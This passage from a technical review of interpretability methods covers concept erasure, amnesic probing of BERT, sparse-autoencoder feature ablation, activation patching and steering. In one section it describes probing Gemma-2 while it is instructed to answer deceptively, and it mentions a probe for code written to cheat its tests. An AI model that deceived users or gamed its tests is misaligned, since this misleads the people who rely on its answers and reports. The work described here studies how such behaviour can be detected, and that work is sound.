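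Mean projection meets this condition, but it may change the activations more than necessary. The method LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, equalises the averages with the smallest possible mean squared change:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+}PW\,(h-\mathbb{E}[h])$$

Here W rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P projects onto the directions that covary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. If a concept shifts only one activation, mean projection sets that activation to a constant. LEACE replaces it with the best linear prediction from the other activations, which preserves more of what it shared with them.

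The guarantee applies to loss and does not extend to accuracy. Suppose an activation is 0 whenever a concept is absent. When the concept is present, the activation is −1 in 90% of cases and 9 in the other 10%. Both groups average 0, yet a threshold at −0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced dataset correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn about such outliers, which can pull a group's average away from most of its members.

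*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that nonlinear classifiers may also still detect the concept. In the earlier example, where a concept is present when exactly one of two activations is 1, the average activations are already the same with and without the concept, so LEACE would change nothing. In the word embeddings of Haghighatkhah and colleagues, a nonlinear classifier still identified gender 81.6% of the time after mean projection and 85.0% of the time after INLP. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) presents a method that can reduce the accuracy of nonlinear probes to near chance, but stronger erasure requires keeping fewer dimensions. *LEACE* conjectures that preventing every nonlinear classifier from detecting a concept without damaging the representation is impossible unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

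### What erasing grammar did to BERT

Elazar and colleagues used INLP to erase six grammatical properties, one at a time, from BERT's last layer:

| Property | Number of values | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (commonest value) | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 41 | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.05% | 12.31% |
| Fine part of speech | 45 | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.31% | 56.47% |
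| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Named entity type | 19 | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Start of a phrase | 2 | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| End of a phrase | 2 | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.32% | 93.86% |

Before any erasure, BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy because it could see the word it had to predict. A probe could find the start of a phrase 85.1% of the time, yet erasing this information slightly improved word prediction, from 94.00% to 94.21%. Erasing the fine part of speech, which was tested on different text, cut accuracy from 94.12% to 12.31%, far below the 56.47% that remained after random removal.

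Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of erasure (absolute rank correlation of about 0.09, p = 0.87). Elazar and colleagues concluded that a network does not necessarily use the information that a probe can read.

The lack of correlation is weak support for this conclusion, because with only six properties a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Accuracy also fell further the more directions INLP removed, without exception. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the number of directions removed make it hard to compare the importance of the properties.

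The phrase boundaries are better evidence, but the result depends on whether the word is masked. A second version of the experiment masked the word, as in BERT's own training, and accuracy before erasure was 57.71%. Erasing phrase starts reduced this to 56.89%, compared with 57.46% for random removal. Erasing phrase ends reduced it to 56.19%, compared with 57.27% for random removal. These losses are small, but they suggest that BERT makes some use of phrase boundaries when it predicts a word from its context.

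Erasing coarse parts of speech from the masked version also reduced accuracy far more for some words than for others. BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, and on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some cases it predicted "rotate" instead of "and", or "say" instead of "of". Knowing that a word is a conjunction narrows it to a few candidates, far fewer than the thousands of possible nouns.

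*Probing via Prompting* ran a related test on the language model GPT-2 by removing attention heads, the components that move information between words. For each of five properties, it removed the 96 of GPT-2's 144 heads that were most useful for reading that property. The model's loss rose by between 3.62 and 4.22, depending on the property. Removing 96 random heads raised it by 3.52, so most of the increase had little to do with the particular property. The paper concludes that probe accuracy does not reflect importance. But the properties rank in the same order on both measures, except that part of speech comes first for accuracy and third for importance.

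### Repeating the test with smaller edits

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for three of the six properties. These are the word accuracies when BERT could see the word, starting again from 94.12%:

| Edit | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
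| INLP | 8.74% | 14.60% | 72.95% |
| Equally many random directions | 4.67% | 4.86% | 90.21% |
| Mean projection | 79.49% | 65.39% | 86.87% |
| Equally many random directions | 93.98% | 93.85% | 94.05% |
| LEACE | 86.82% | 70.96% | 90.18% |
| Equally many random directions | 93.71% | 94.01% | 93.95% |

For dependency labels and fine parts of speech, random removal now did more harm than INLP, so by the rule in step 4 the test gives no evidence that BERT uses either property. Mean projection and LEACE each removed only 41 directions for dependency labels and 45 for fine parts of speech, while INLP removed 779 and 765. These two methods did much less harm than INLP, but clearly more than their random controls.

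INLP's control may have removed more dimensions than INLP did. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and random directions are almost always linearly independent, so removing 779 of them should leave nothing and removing 765 should leave three dimensions. INLP's own directions overlap, so it removes fewer dimensions. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used INLP to erase dependency labels from the masked version of BERT, removing 738 directions eliminated only 425 dimensions. An accuracy of 4.67% is probably what BERT scores by predicting the same word every time, and a comparison so close to that floor can hardly show which information BERT uses.

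For the gentler methods, mean projection and LEACE, the control errs the other way, by changing the activations too little. In the same masked test, activations kept a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the originals after random removal, but 0.81 after mean projection and 0.89 after LEACE (1 would mean no change in direction). Some of the extra damage from these two methods might therefore come from the size of the edit. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both methods greatly reduced accuracy on determiners but hardly affected verbs and nouns.

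The repeat therefore supports the claim that BERT's predictions depend on grammatical information, but the effects were much smaller than in the first study. Erasing dependency labels had caused a drop of 87 points in the first study, compared with 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. For fine parts of speech, the drop shrank from 82 points to 29 and 23, respectively. The coarse part of speech was again the easiest of the three properties to decode and the least damaging to erase. Comparing it with the fine tags is a little unfair, though, because a word's fine tag usually determines its coarse tag, so erasing the fine tags also removes the coarse ones.

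Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data for phrase boundaries and named entities. They argue that testing these would have added little because INLP had given no clear results for them. That is reasonable for phrase boundaries, since INLP had already made them undetectable to linear probes without lowering performance. But in the first study, erasing named entities lowered performance by 10.9 points, compared with 1.4 for random removal, so a gentler method could well have changed that estimate.

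When they also restored the true dependency labels, accuracy reached 96.8% for mean projection and 96.6% for LEACE, but only 87.1% for INLP, which must have destroyed other useful information. Recovery is less conclusive than failure to recover because, as Elazar and colleagues note, the labels can make up for the loss of unrelated information. The restored accuracies exceed the original 94.12%, so the labels and the retraining added something that BERT didn't have before. Elazar and colleagues found that the same treatment improved even unedited activations by three to four points.

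### When erasure makes no difference

The opposite problem occurs when erasing a concept does no harm, although the network should need it. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) looked for this in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. "She owns a poodle" implies "She owns a dog", but negation reverses the implication, so "She doesn't own a dog" implies "She doesn't own a poodle". Two features determine the right answer in the paper's dataset: how the swapped phrases are related (more general, more specific or neither) and whether the context preserves or reverses the direction of the implication.

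One of their models, a version of BERT's successor RoBERTa, answered 79.8% of the questions correctly. They used INLP on the activations that feed its final classifier, with these results:

| What they erased | Fall in probe accuracy | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the phrases | 40.4 points | +0.06 points |
| Direction of the context | 46.2 points | −0.09 points |
| Both features together | 44.0 points | +0.32 points |
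| The right answer itself | 37.5 points | −1.57 points |

By the logic of amnesic probing, the model uses neither feature and barely uses its representation of the right answer to answer correctly. A second RoBERTa model gave a more plausible result in one respect, losing 16.5 points when the answer was erased, but it too lost only 1.7 points when both features were erased.

Rozanova and colleagues think it unlikely that the models use shortcuts that happen to give the right answers, and shortcuts wouldn't explain why erasing the answer did so little. They suspect instead that INLP removed too few directions, since their features have only two or three values. Removing small numbers of random directions never affected the task either. If the activations store the same information many times, a few projections may miss some copies. But the probes should also have detected any copy that a linear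 classifier could use, and their accuracy had fallen to about chance.

The remaining possible explanation is that nonlinear remnants survived the erasure. Rozanova and colleagues discount this because the model's final layer is linear and couldn't use them. But this argument conflicts with their own result. If the classifier is linear, it gave the right answer 78% of the time from activations in which linear probes could no longer find that answer. Either the erasure was incomplete, or the classifier isn't linear. RoBERTa's standard classifier has a nonlinear hidden layer before its linear output. If the edited activations entered before that layer, nonlinear remnants could explain the whole result.

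They are a less likely explanation for the phrase boundaries in BERT. Elazar and colleagues say the part of the network after their erasure is BERT's embedding matrix, which is linear.

Rozanova and colleagues also tried the reverse edit, called mnestic probing, which keeps only the directions that the probes found and removes everything else. Task accuracy rose steeply as they added directions for the answer or for the two features combined, and almost as steeply for the relation between the phrases. Accuracy rose little faster with directions for the direction of the context than with random ones. So the directions for the relation carry enough information for much of the task, even though the model can do the task without them. Random directions are an unreliable baseline, because keeping as few as three sometimes matched the full model's accuracy and sometimes gave far lower accuracy.

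### Concepts that come back

When researchers erase a concept from an early layer, later layers can rebuild it. With the words visible, Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from each of BERT's first seven layers in turn, then trained new probes on the layers above. These probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. When they erased the concept from the later layers, accuracy fell by 17 to 46 points.

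In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) found an even faster recovery in AION-1, a model that can estimate a galaxy's redshift (a guide to its distance) from images and brightness measurements. They used LEACE to erase one concept, how far a galaxy's light spreads, from the output of the first of 12 blocks. The R² of a linear probe for the concept fell from 0.903 to 0. After the attention step of the next block it was 0.909, almost the same as without erasure. The network may have rebuilt the concept from nonlinear remnants, or from information left at individual image positions, since the probe read only their average.

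The erasure still lowered the R² of a redshift probe at the end of the network by 0.054, compared with 0.011 for a control that erased shuffled labels. The rebuilt version therefore did not fully replace the original. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a network may use a property even when removing it from one place changes nothing.

One remedy is to erase the concept at every layer, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. The method starts at the first layer and fits each eraser only after applying the earlier ones, because each edit changes what later layers receive. Scrubbing parts of speech from the language model LLaMA 7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Another linear method, SAL, raised the loss to 3.24 bits per byte, so using SAL alone would have led to an overestimate of how much the model relies on parts of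 speech.

Even LEACE may have done some damage unrelated to the erased concept in this test. The loss of a second model, Pythia 12B, rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits. A model that predicted every token from its frequency alone would score 2.66 bits. Losing word classes shouldn't make Pythia worse than that, so the edits probably also pushed the activations outside the range that later layers can handle.

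### Completeness and selectivity

Barez and colleagues describe both risks in their survey: an erasure may leave residual information or affect other concepts. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure each with a score between 0 and 1. Completeness is how thoroughly an edit changes the target concept, and selectivity is how little it changes other concepts. (This is not the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang measure with control tasks.)

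Both scores come from validation probes, which Canby and colleagues train on separate data and then apply to the edited activations. If an erasure is complete, the validation probe should give equal probability to all k values of the concept. Let P̂ be the probabilities it actually gives, U the equal ones, and δ the total variation distance between them, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. For erasure,

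$$\text{completeness} = 1-\frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat P,U)$$

For example, if a probe for singular or plural still gives "plural" a probability of 0.8, the distance is 0.3 and the completeness is 0.4. For another concept with probabilities P before the edit and P̂ after it,

$$\text{selectivity} = 1-\frac{\delta(\hat P,P)}{m}$$

where m is the largest distance possible. The harmonic mean of the two scores, which they call reliability, is low if either score is low.

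They tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "The boy with the keys [locks or lock] the door". The target concept was the number of the subject ("boy"), and the other concept was the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). Two of the methods erase the subject's number. The other four are counterfactual, which means that they try to change singular to plural or the reverse. At the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting, the scores were:

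| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Linear counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Nonlinear counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

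AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but it pushes activations across the classifiers' decision boundaries instead of removing the component the classifiers use. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure scores badly because natural text doesn't produce activations like the erased ones. An English noun such as "boy" is always either singular or plural in a sentence, so the validation probes were never trained on activations with number removed.

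A low completeness score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the concept survived. If a probe gave "singular" a probability of 0.9 for every edited input, completeness would be only 0.2, although the probe's outputs would contain no information about the subject. Training a new probe on the edited activations, as INLP does in each round, is a better test of whether information remains. But the rest of BERT, like the validation probe, was trained on ordinary activations and isn't retrained after the edit. If it processes a subject whose number has been erased as singular, it may predict the wrong verb form for plural subjects and the right one for singular subjects, so the average loss of accuracy will depend on how common each kind is in the test.

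The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was in layers 10 to 12. More reliable edits also tended to change BERT's choice of verb more, as one would expect if BERT uses the subject's number to choose the verb. However, the selectivity scores cover only one other concept, and an edit can harm concepts that nobody has probed for. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) found that in small networks that stored two features at opposite ends of a single direction, erasing one feature with LEACE more than doubled the network's error on the other.

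## Do the features that reveal a concept also drive behaviour?

Erasure removes all the information about a concept that a linear probe can read. If performance then falls, the network used some of that information, but it may have ignored the rest. Researchers can narrow down which parts it used by splitting the activations into smaller pieces, called features, and changing a few at a time.

### Features and three ways to change them

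The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any one input. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write its two halves as

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here h is the vector of activations at one layer, f lists how active each feature is, and σ turns small or negative values into zeros. Feature i has a direction dᵢ, the ith column of W_dec, so the rebuilt activations ĥ are the sum of the fᵢdᵢ plus a constant. SAE training uses no concept labels. People name the features afterwards, mostly from the texts that activate them, so a name like "hair" describes a dependence between the feature and the input.

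Ablation subtracts the contribution of a chosen set S of features:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i\in S} f_i d_i$$

The other features at that layer and the part of h that the SAE does not reconstruct stay the same. Ablating a feature that is already at 0 changes nothing, so ablation tests a feature only on inputs that activate it.

Activation patching is the general form of the interchange intervention on the addition network. It copies an activation from a run on one input (the source) into the same place in a run on another (the target). Everything else at that layer keeps its value from the target run. The network produced the copied value itself, but that value may contain much more than the concept we care about.

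Steering adds a multiple of some direction v:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The part of h at right angles to v stays fixed. The strength α can be any number, so steering can push the activations further than any real input would.

All three edits leave the input and the earlier layers alone and let the later layers recompute.

### A truth probe, feature by feature

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used an SAE to take apart a probe for truth. They gave the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded the activations at layer 20 just before it answered "True" or "False". The probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98). Apart from a constant and the reconstruction error, its reading is a sum over the SAE's 16,384 features:

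$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i)$$

The features were ranked in two ways. The first ranking uses |wᵀdᵢ|, which measures how closely a feature's direction lines up with the probe. The second uses the average size of ∂M/∂fᵢ, where M is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". This measures how sensitive the answer is to a small change in the feature.

The two rankings had little in common. They shared 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200, compared with 0.02 and 2.4 expected by chance. The overlap was between 11% and 14% at every list size tested, and the rank correlation over all features was 0.10.

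They then ablated three equally sized sets of features: those near the top of both rankings ("shared"), those that ranked high only for the probe ("probe-only"), and random ones. Ablating 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating probe-only features flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. But ablating probe-only features shifted the probe's reading by 24%, compared with 5% for shared ones.

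Large edits can change answers by breaking the model, so Tiwari and colleagues checked for damage. The model still always answered "True" or "False", but this is a weak check, because a model could keep to the format even if the edit had damaged its ability to recall facts. The small size of the edit is more convincing evidence against damage. On average, the shared features made up only 5.7% of the length of the activation vector. The 16 features most aligned with the probe made up 13.9%, yet ablating them flipped fewer answers.

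In repeated runs, ablating shared features consistently flipped the most answers, followed by probe-only features and then random ones. Over five random seeds, the flip rates averaged 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%, respectively. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the data and ablated them on the other half, the rates were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%, so the gap between shared and probe-only features was a little smaller. The effect also depended on the topic. Ablating shared features flipped 24% of answers about Spanish translations, but none about which class an animal belongs to.

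In a test with 800 statements, the edit flipped 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues take this as a sign that the shared features carry evidence for "True". Part of the imbalance arises because the model had answered "True" 710 times and "False" only 90 times before the edit. Even so, 12% of the "True" answers flipped, compared with 4% of the "False" ones. The model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the edit didn't make it more honest.

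Ablating the top 96 shared features flipped 31% of answers, the highest rate, but ablating all 126 flipped only 10%, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. A researcher who tested only the full set would have badly underestimated the effect of the top features.

The most informative comparison is between different ways of choosing 16 features:

| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's reading |
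|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 40% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The features in the first row were chosen by how active they are as well as how closely they align with the probe. They moved both the probe and the behaviour more than any other set. Removing the probe's direction from the activations flipped 18.1% of answers, hardly more than ablating these 16 features did. So the paper's title is stronger than its result. The information the probe read did influence the answers, but the geometry of its weights was misleading. Ranking features by gradient alone worked no better, probably for a similar reason. To a first approximation, ablating a feature changes M by the feature's activation times its gradient, and the gradient ranking leaves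 out the activation.

Tiwari and colleagues also conclude that the shared features account for about two thirds of the effect of the probe's direction, because removing them flips 12.1% of answers and removing the whole direction flips 18.1%. I doubt this. Removing the whole direction eliminates the probe's reading, whereas removing the shared features shifts it by only 5%. The directions of the shared features also have components that the probe doesn't read, and much of the features' effect on the answer may come from those components.

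These results come from one model, one layer, one SAE and one probe. Tiwari and colleagues tried to repeat the analysis in Qwen3-8B with a probe that detects code written to cheat its tests, but the SAE preserved only 26% of that probe's signal. Ablating the features that mattered most changed about a third of the probe's classifications on the rebuilt activations and almost none on the real ones. They also left out a second truth probe, a logistic regression, because its most important features depended on a technical setting. When that setting changed, training accuracy stayed at 98% or higher, but the overlap between the probe's top 30 features and the original 30 fell as low as 0.07 (where 1 means identical lists), so two probes can be about equally accurate and have almost entirely different top features.

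### Tokens that hold a count

In the truth experiment, the probe's direction had at least some influence. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found places where a probe succeeds but an edit has no effect, and places where nearly the reverse happens. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles, from 1 to 10, until it made no mistakes. This kind of network cuts an image into patches and keeps a vector, called a token, for each patch. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the others through attention, and the final classifier uses it to produce the answer.

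Huang and Chang used two images, one with a square and a rectangle and the other with only the square. When they copied the rectangle's tokens from the first image's run into an early layer of the second's, the answer changed from 1 to 2. This amounts to pasting in the rectangle. In the middle layers, copying the square's token had the same effect, even though the square is the same in both images, so by then its token must have held information about the rest of the image.

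They compared these results with linear probes that had to read the count from a single token:

| | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Object tokens: probe accuracy | Low but rising | Above 90% |
| Object tokens: does patching change the answer? | Yes | No |
| CLS token: probe accuracy | Above 90% | Above 90% |
| CLS token: does patching change the answer? | No | Yes |

The final object tokens resemble the unused unit in the addition network. After the last attention step, information in them cannot reach the classifier, even if a probe can read it accurately. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that later layers undo a patch to the CLS token in the middle layers because attention is still writing new information into that token.

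The middle object tokens are harder to interpret because the probe and the patch test different things. Success with the probe meant reading the exact count, while success with the patch only meant changing the answer from 1 to 2. A rough signal such as "there are other objects" could be enough to change the answer but not to give the exact count. Another of Huang and Chang's examples fits this explanation: moving a rectangle's token from an image with three objects into an image that showed only the rectangle raised the answer to 2, never to 3. So the tokens probably hold some information about the count, but not an exact count in a form that a linear probe can read. Huang and Chang saw the same patterns in 20 pairs of images, all with this one network and these simple shapes.

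### Features that look separate

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing a feature that predicts only one concept affects only that concept. They used generated sentences, which they labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or fantasy). They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

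By correlation, the features looked well separated. If Rᵢⱼ is the importance of feature i for predicting concept j, the disentanglement of a feature is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j R_{ij}\log R_{ij}$$

which is near 1 when the feature predicts a single concept and near 0 when it predicts all of them equally well. All the SAEs scored high. The weakness they did show was that each concept was spread over many features, and a probe usually needed about ten of them to do its best. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering one feature might have too little effect on its own concept, but would leave the others alone.

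To steer, they set the feature to five times its largest normal value, decoded the result, and added back the reconstruction error ε:

$$h' = \text{decode}\big(f \mid do(f_i = 5\max f_i)\big) + \varepsilon$$

Adding ε ensures that any change comes from the steering, not the SAE's reconstruction error. They measured the effect on each concept with probes at the model's last layer. They defined a feature's selectivity as the change in its own concept's value divided by the total change in the values of all other concepts.

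Steering increased the target concept, but it also moved many others. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of SAE and how correlated the concepts were in the training data. These figures make the interference look worse than it is, because the denominator adds up the changes in seven to nine values ("past tense", "positive" and so on). At a selectivity of 0.5, each unrelated value moves about a quarter as far as the target on average, which is still considerable interference for features that each seemed to represent one concept.

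However, the effect of steering two features at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of at least 0.98). So two features can act independently even when each moves several concepts. This result is limited because steering at five times the largest normal value is a hard push, and because the outcome is a probe's reading rather than the text the model writes.

Another possible cause is that Mueller and colleagues steered the feature that correlated best with the concept in the input. Arad and colleagues find that the features that detect a concept are rarely the ones that make the model write about it. They gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 words its direction would promote most if it fed straight into the output. The input score is the share of the feature's activating words that are on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature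 after a neutral prompt raises the highest-ranked word on the list.

In general, high input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones. In one example, a layer 8 feature that was active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with this feature had no visible effect on the story the model was writing, and stronger steering produced "school school school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With the right amount of steering, the model wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess.

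Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores makes steering two to three times better than the results an earlier benchmark published for SAEs. In their own runs, discarding these features raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another, so the choice of features explains only part of the improvement. Researchers have to intervene on a feature to measure its output score and couldn't have obtained it from the texts that activate the feature.

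### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a general account of why moving along a readable direction may do little. They measure a concept by the total probability of the words that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let p be the model's probabilities for the next word, and let r be a vector with a 1 for each word that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other word. A small step v in the activations changes the words' scores by about Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activations. Converting scores to probabilities then gives

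$$r^\top\Delta p \approx r^\top\big(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)Jv = \text{Cov}_p(r, Jv)$$

A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

$$r^\top\Delta p \approx \underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}}\;\underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\;\underbrace{\text{Corr}_p(r, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

Capacity is how much the step changes the scores. It is 0 for the unused unit in the addition network, because that unit's output weight is 0. Responsiveness depends only on how likely the concept already is. If the concept's words have a total probability of π, responsiveness is σ_p(r) = √(π(1 − π)), which is 0.5 when π is 50% but only 0.03 when π is 0.1%. Alignment measures whether the scores that rise belong to the concept's words. If it is negative, the step makes the concept less likely. A probe can be accurate whatever these three numbers are,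 because its accuracy depends only on a difference in activations between inputs with and without the concept.

One experiment used the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". At each position, the researchers pushed the activations in a direction for "green" and calculated the effect on the probability that the next word is "green". The last position had the highest capacity, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". The push had 3.2 times as much effect at that earlier word as at the last position. How well the same direction controls the output can therefore vary by position, even within one short prompt.

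Measurements on four language models and 50 concepts suggest that directions usually have low capacity. The output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, around 1% of the dimensions. Directions from linear probes had 38% more capacity than random ones, and directions from the average activation without the concept to the average with it had 90% more. The best direction for a concept also varied with the text. In early layers, the best direction for one text kept less than a tenth of its alignment in another.

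Shafran and Geva then sorted real interventions by whether each factor was in its top or bottom quarter. Compared with cases where all three factors were high, the effect was 84% smaller when capacity was low and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low. Low alignment could reverse the effect. Much of this follows from the formula, which multiplies the factors, so the result is small when any one of them is. The experiment also shows that a formula for tiny steps still sorts larger ones correctly.

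They also trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the most capacity. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. So ordinary probes get a little of their accuracy from directions that the rest of the network hardly responds to. The new probes often steered about as well as the difference between the averages, which takes no such training.

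### The size of the push

When a direction does little, it is tempting to push harder. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, study what happens then in a simplified model, where the steered scores are

$$W(h+\alpha v) = Wh + \alpha Wv$$

Each word's score changes at a constant rate as the steering strength α grows. Suppose that "hair" gains 3 points per unit of α, "curls" gains 2, and other words gain nothing. "Curls" first becomes more likely at the expense of the other words, then less likely as "hair" takes up most of the probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls in this way, and that only the words with the highest rate keep rising. Words outside the target concept peak earlier than those inside it, which leaves a useful range of strengths between those peaks. Tests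 on eleven language models supported these predictions.

Arad and colleagues' second feature behaved this way. When they steered it too hard, the model wrote "hair hair hair". Adding a large enough multiple of almost any direction produces this kind of repetition, so it isn't evidence of how the model normally uses the feature. Shafran and Geva similarly found that, as long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the gain in probability went to the 2.5% of words that were already the most likely. Other words gained much only when the steering was strong enough to spoil the text, and in two of the models they gained little even then.

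A push can also work through a part of the network that normal inputs never activate. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, construct a small example with four activations and three hidden units:

$$u_1 = [0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5]_+, \quad u_2 = [h_2 - 0.5]_+, \quad u_3 = [h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4]_+$$

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The network answers "A" if any unit is above 0. Inputs of class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), which switch on u₁ or u₂. Inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), which switch on nothing. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the answer changes to "A" as hoped. But the unit responsible is u₃, which is 0 for all four natural inputs.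 Adding the same vector to the second B input switches on u₁, as a real A input would. The output alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Grant and colleagues point out that some experiments multiply features by as much as 15. They also show that an edit outside the natural range can be harmless, for example if the unusual part doesn't affect later layers. Whether an unnatural edit matters depends on the claim. We can use any strength that works to test whether a direction can control a model. But to find out what the model does by itself, we should keep the strength within the range of normal inputs, and even that may not be enough.

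In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) study distributed alignment search, which learns the direction that, when patched, best produces the source input's answer. The method copies only the part of the activations along that direction, so no single step is larger than in a real input. Yet in one test on the sentiment of a film review, patching the learned direction at the verb moved the answer 86% as far as replacing the whole review did, while patching the entire activation vector there moved it only 9% as far. The learned direction had significantly more effect than the whole vector at 16,489 of the 18,221 places they tested.

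Patching part of a vector can change the output more than patching all of it if the rest has the opposite effect. Suppose two activations are each 1 higher in the source than in the target, and the output weights them by 3 and −2. Patching both raises the output by 1, but patching only the first raises it by 3. The second result is the correct effect of changing the first activation while the second stays fixed. But on these inputs the two always change together, so the network never produces that effect on its own. Training the method to make the new answer as likely as possible favours such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect of replacing the input, its effect just before the output differed from that target by a median of 3%. They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole vector next to that of any learned direction.

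## What do edited and matched inputs show about a concept's effect?

An edit to a network's activations tests a concept only if the edited direction represents that concept. If we edit the input instead, we don't need to find a direction. We change the photograph or text, run the whole network again and compare the outputs. But we then need a second photograph or text in which the concept is different and everything else is as it should be, and researchers have defined that last condition in different ways.

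### From average effects to single inputs

Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect as the average difference in a model's output between setting a concept to one value and setting it to another:

$$\text{CaCE}(c\to c') = \mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(C=c')] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(C=c)]$$

Here f is the model, and X is an input from a process that turns concepts into photographs or texts. Without the "do", the formula compares inputs that happen to have each value of the concept. Goyal and colleagues computed this difference for a milder version of the coloured bars, in which 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red. The difference was 0.21 because red bars were more often horizontal, even though recolouring the bars had no effect.

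The effect also depends on how the inputs are produced. A classifier might respond differently to a street scene with a cut-out car pasted into it than to a photograph of a street with a car in it.

For single inputs, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define an individual version, which they apply to restaurant reviews. Let u stand for everything about the diner and the evening that lay behind a particular review x. The individual effect is

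$$\text{ICaCE}(x,\,c\to c') = \mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(C=c',\,U=u)] - f(x)$$

The first term is still an average, because the same evening could lead to differently worded reviews. If u determines every word, the effect is the output for the changed review minus the output for the original. Averaging individual effects over many reviews gives an estimate of the average effect. We can't recover the individual effects from that average, because effects in opposite directions can cancel out.

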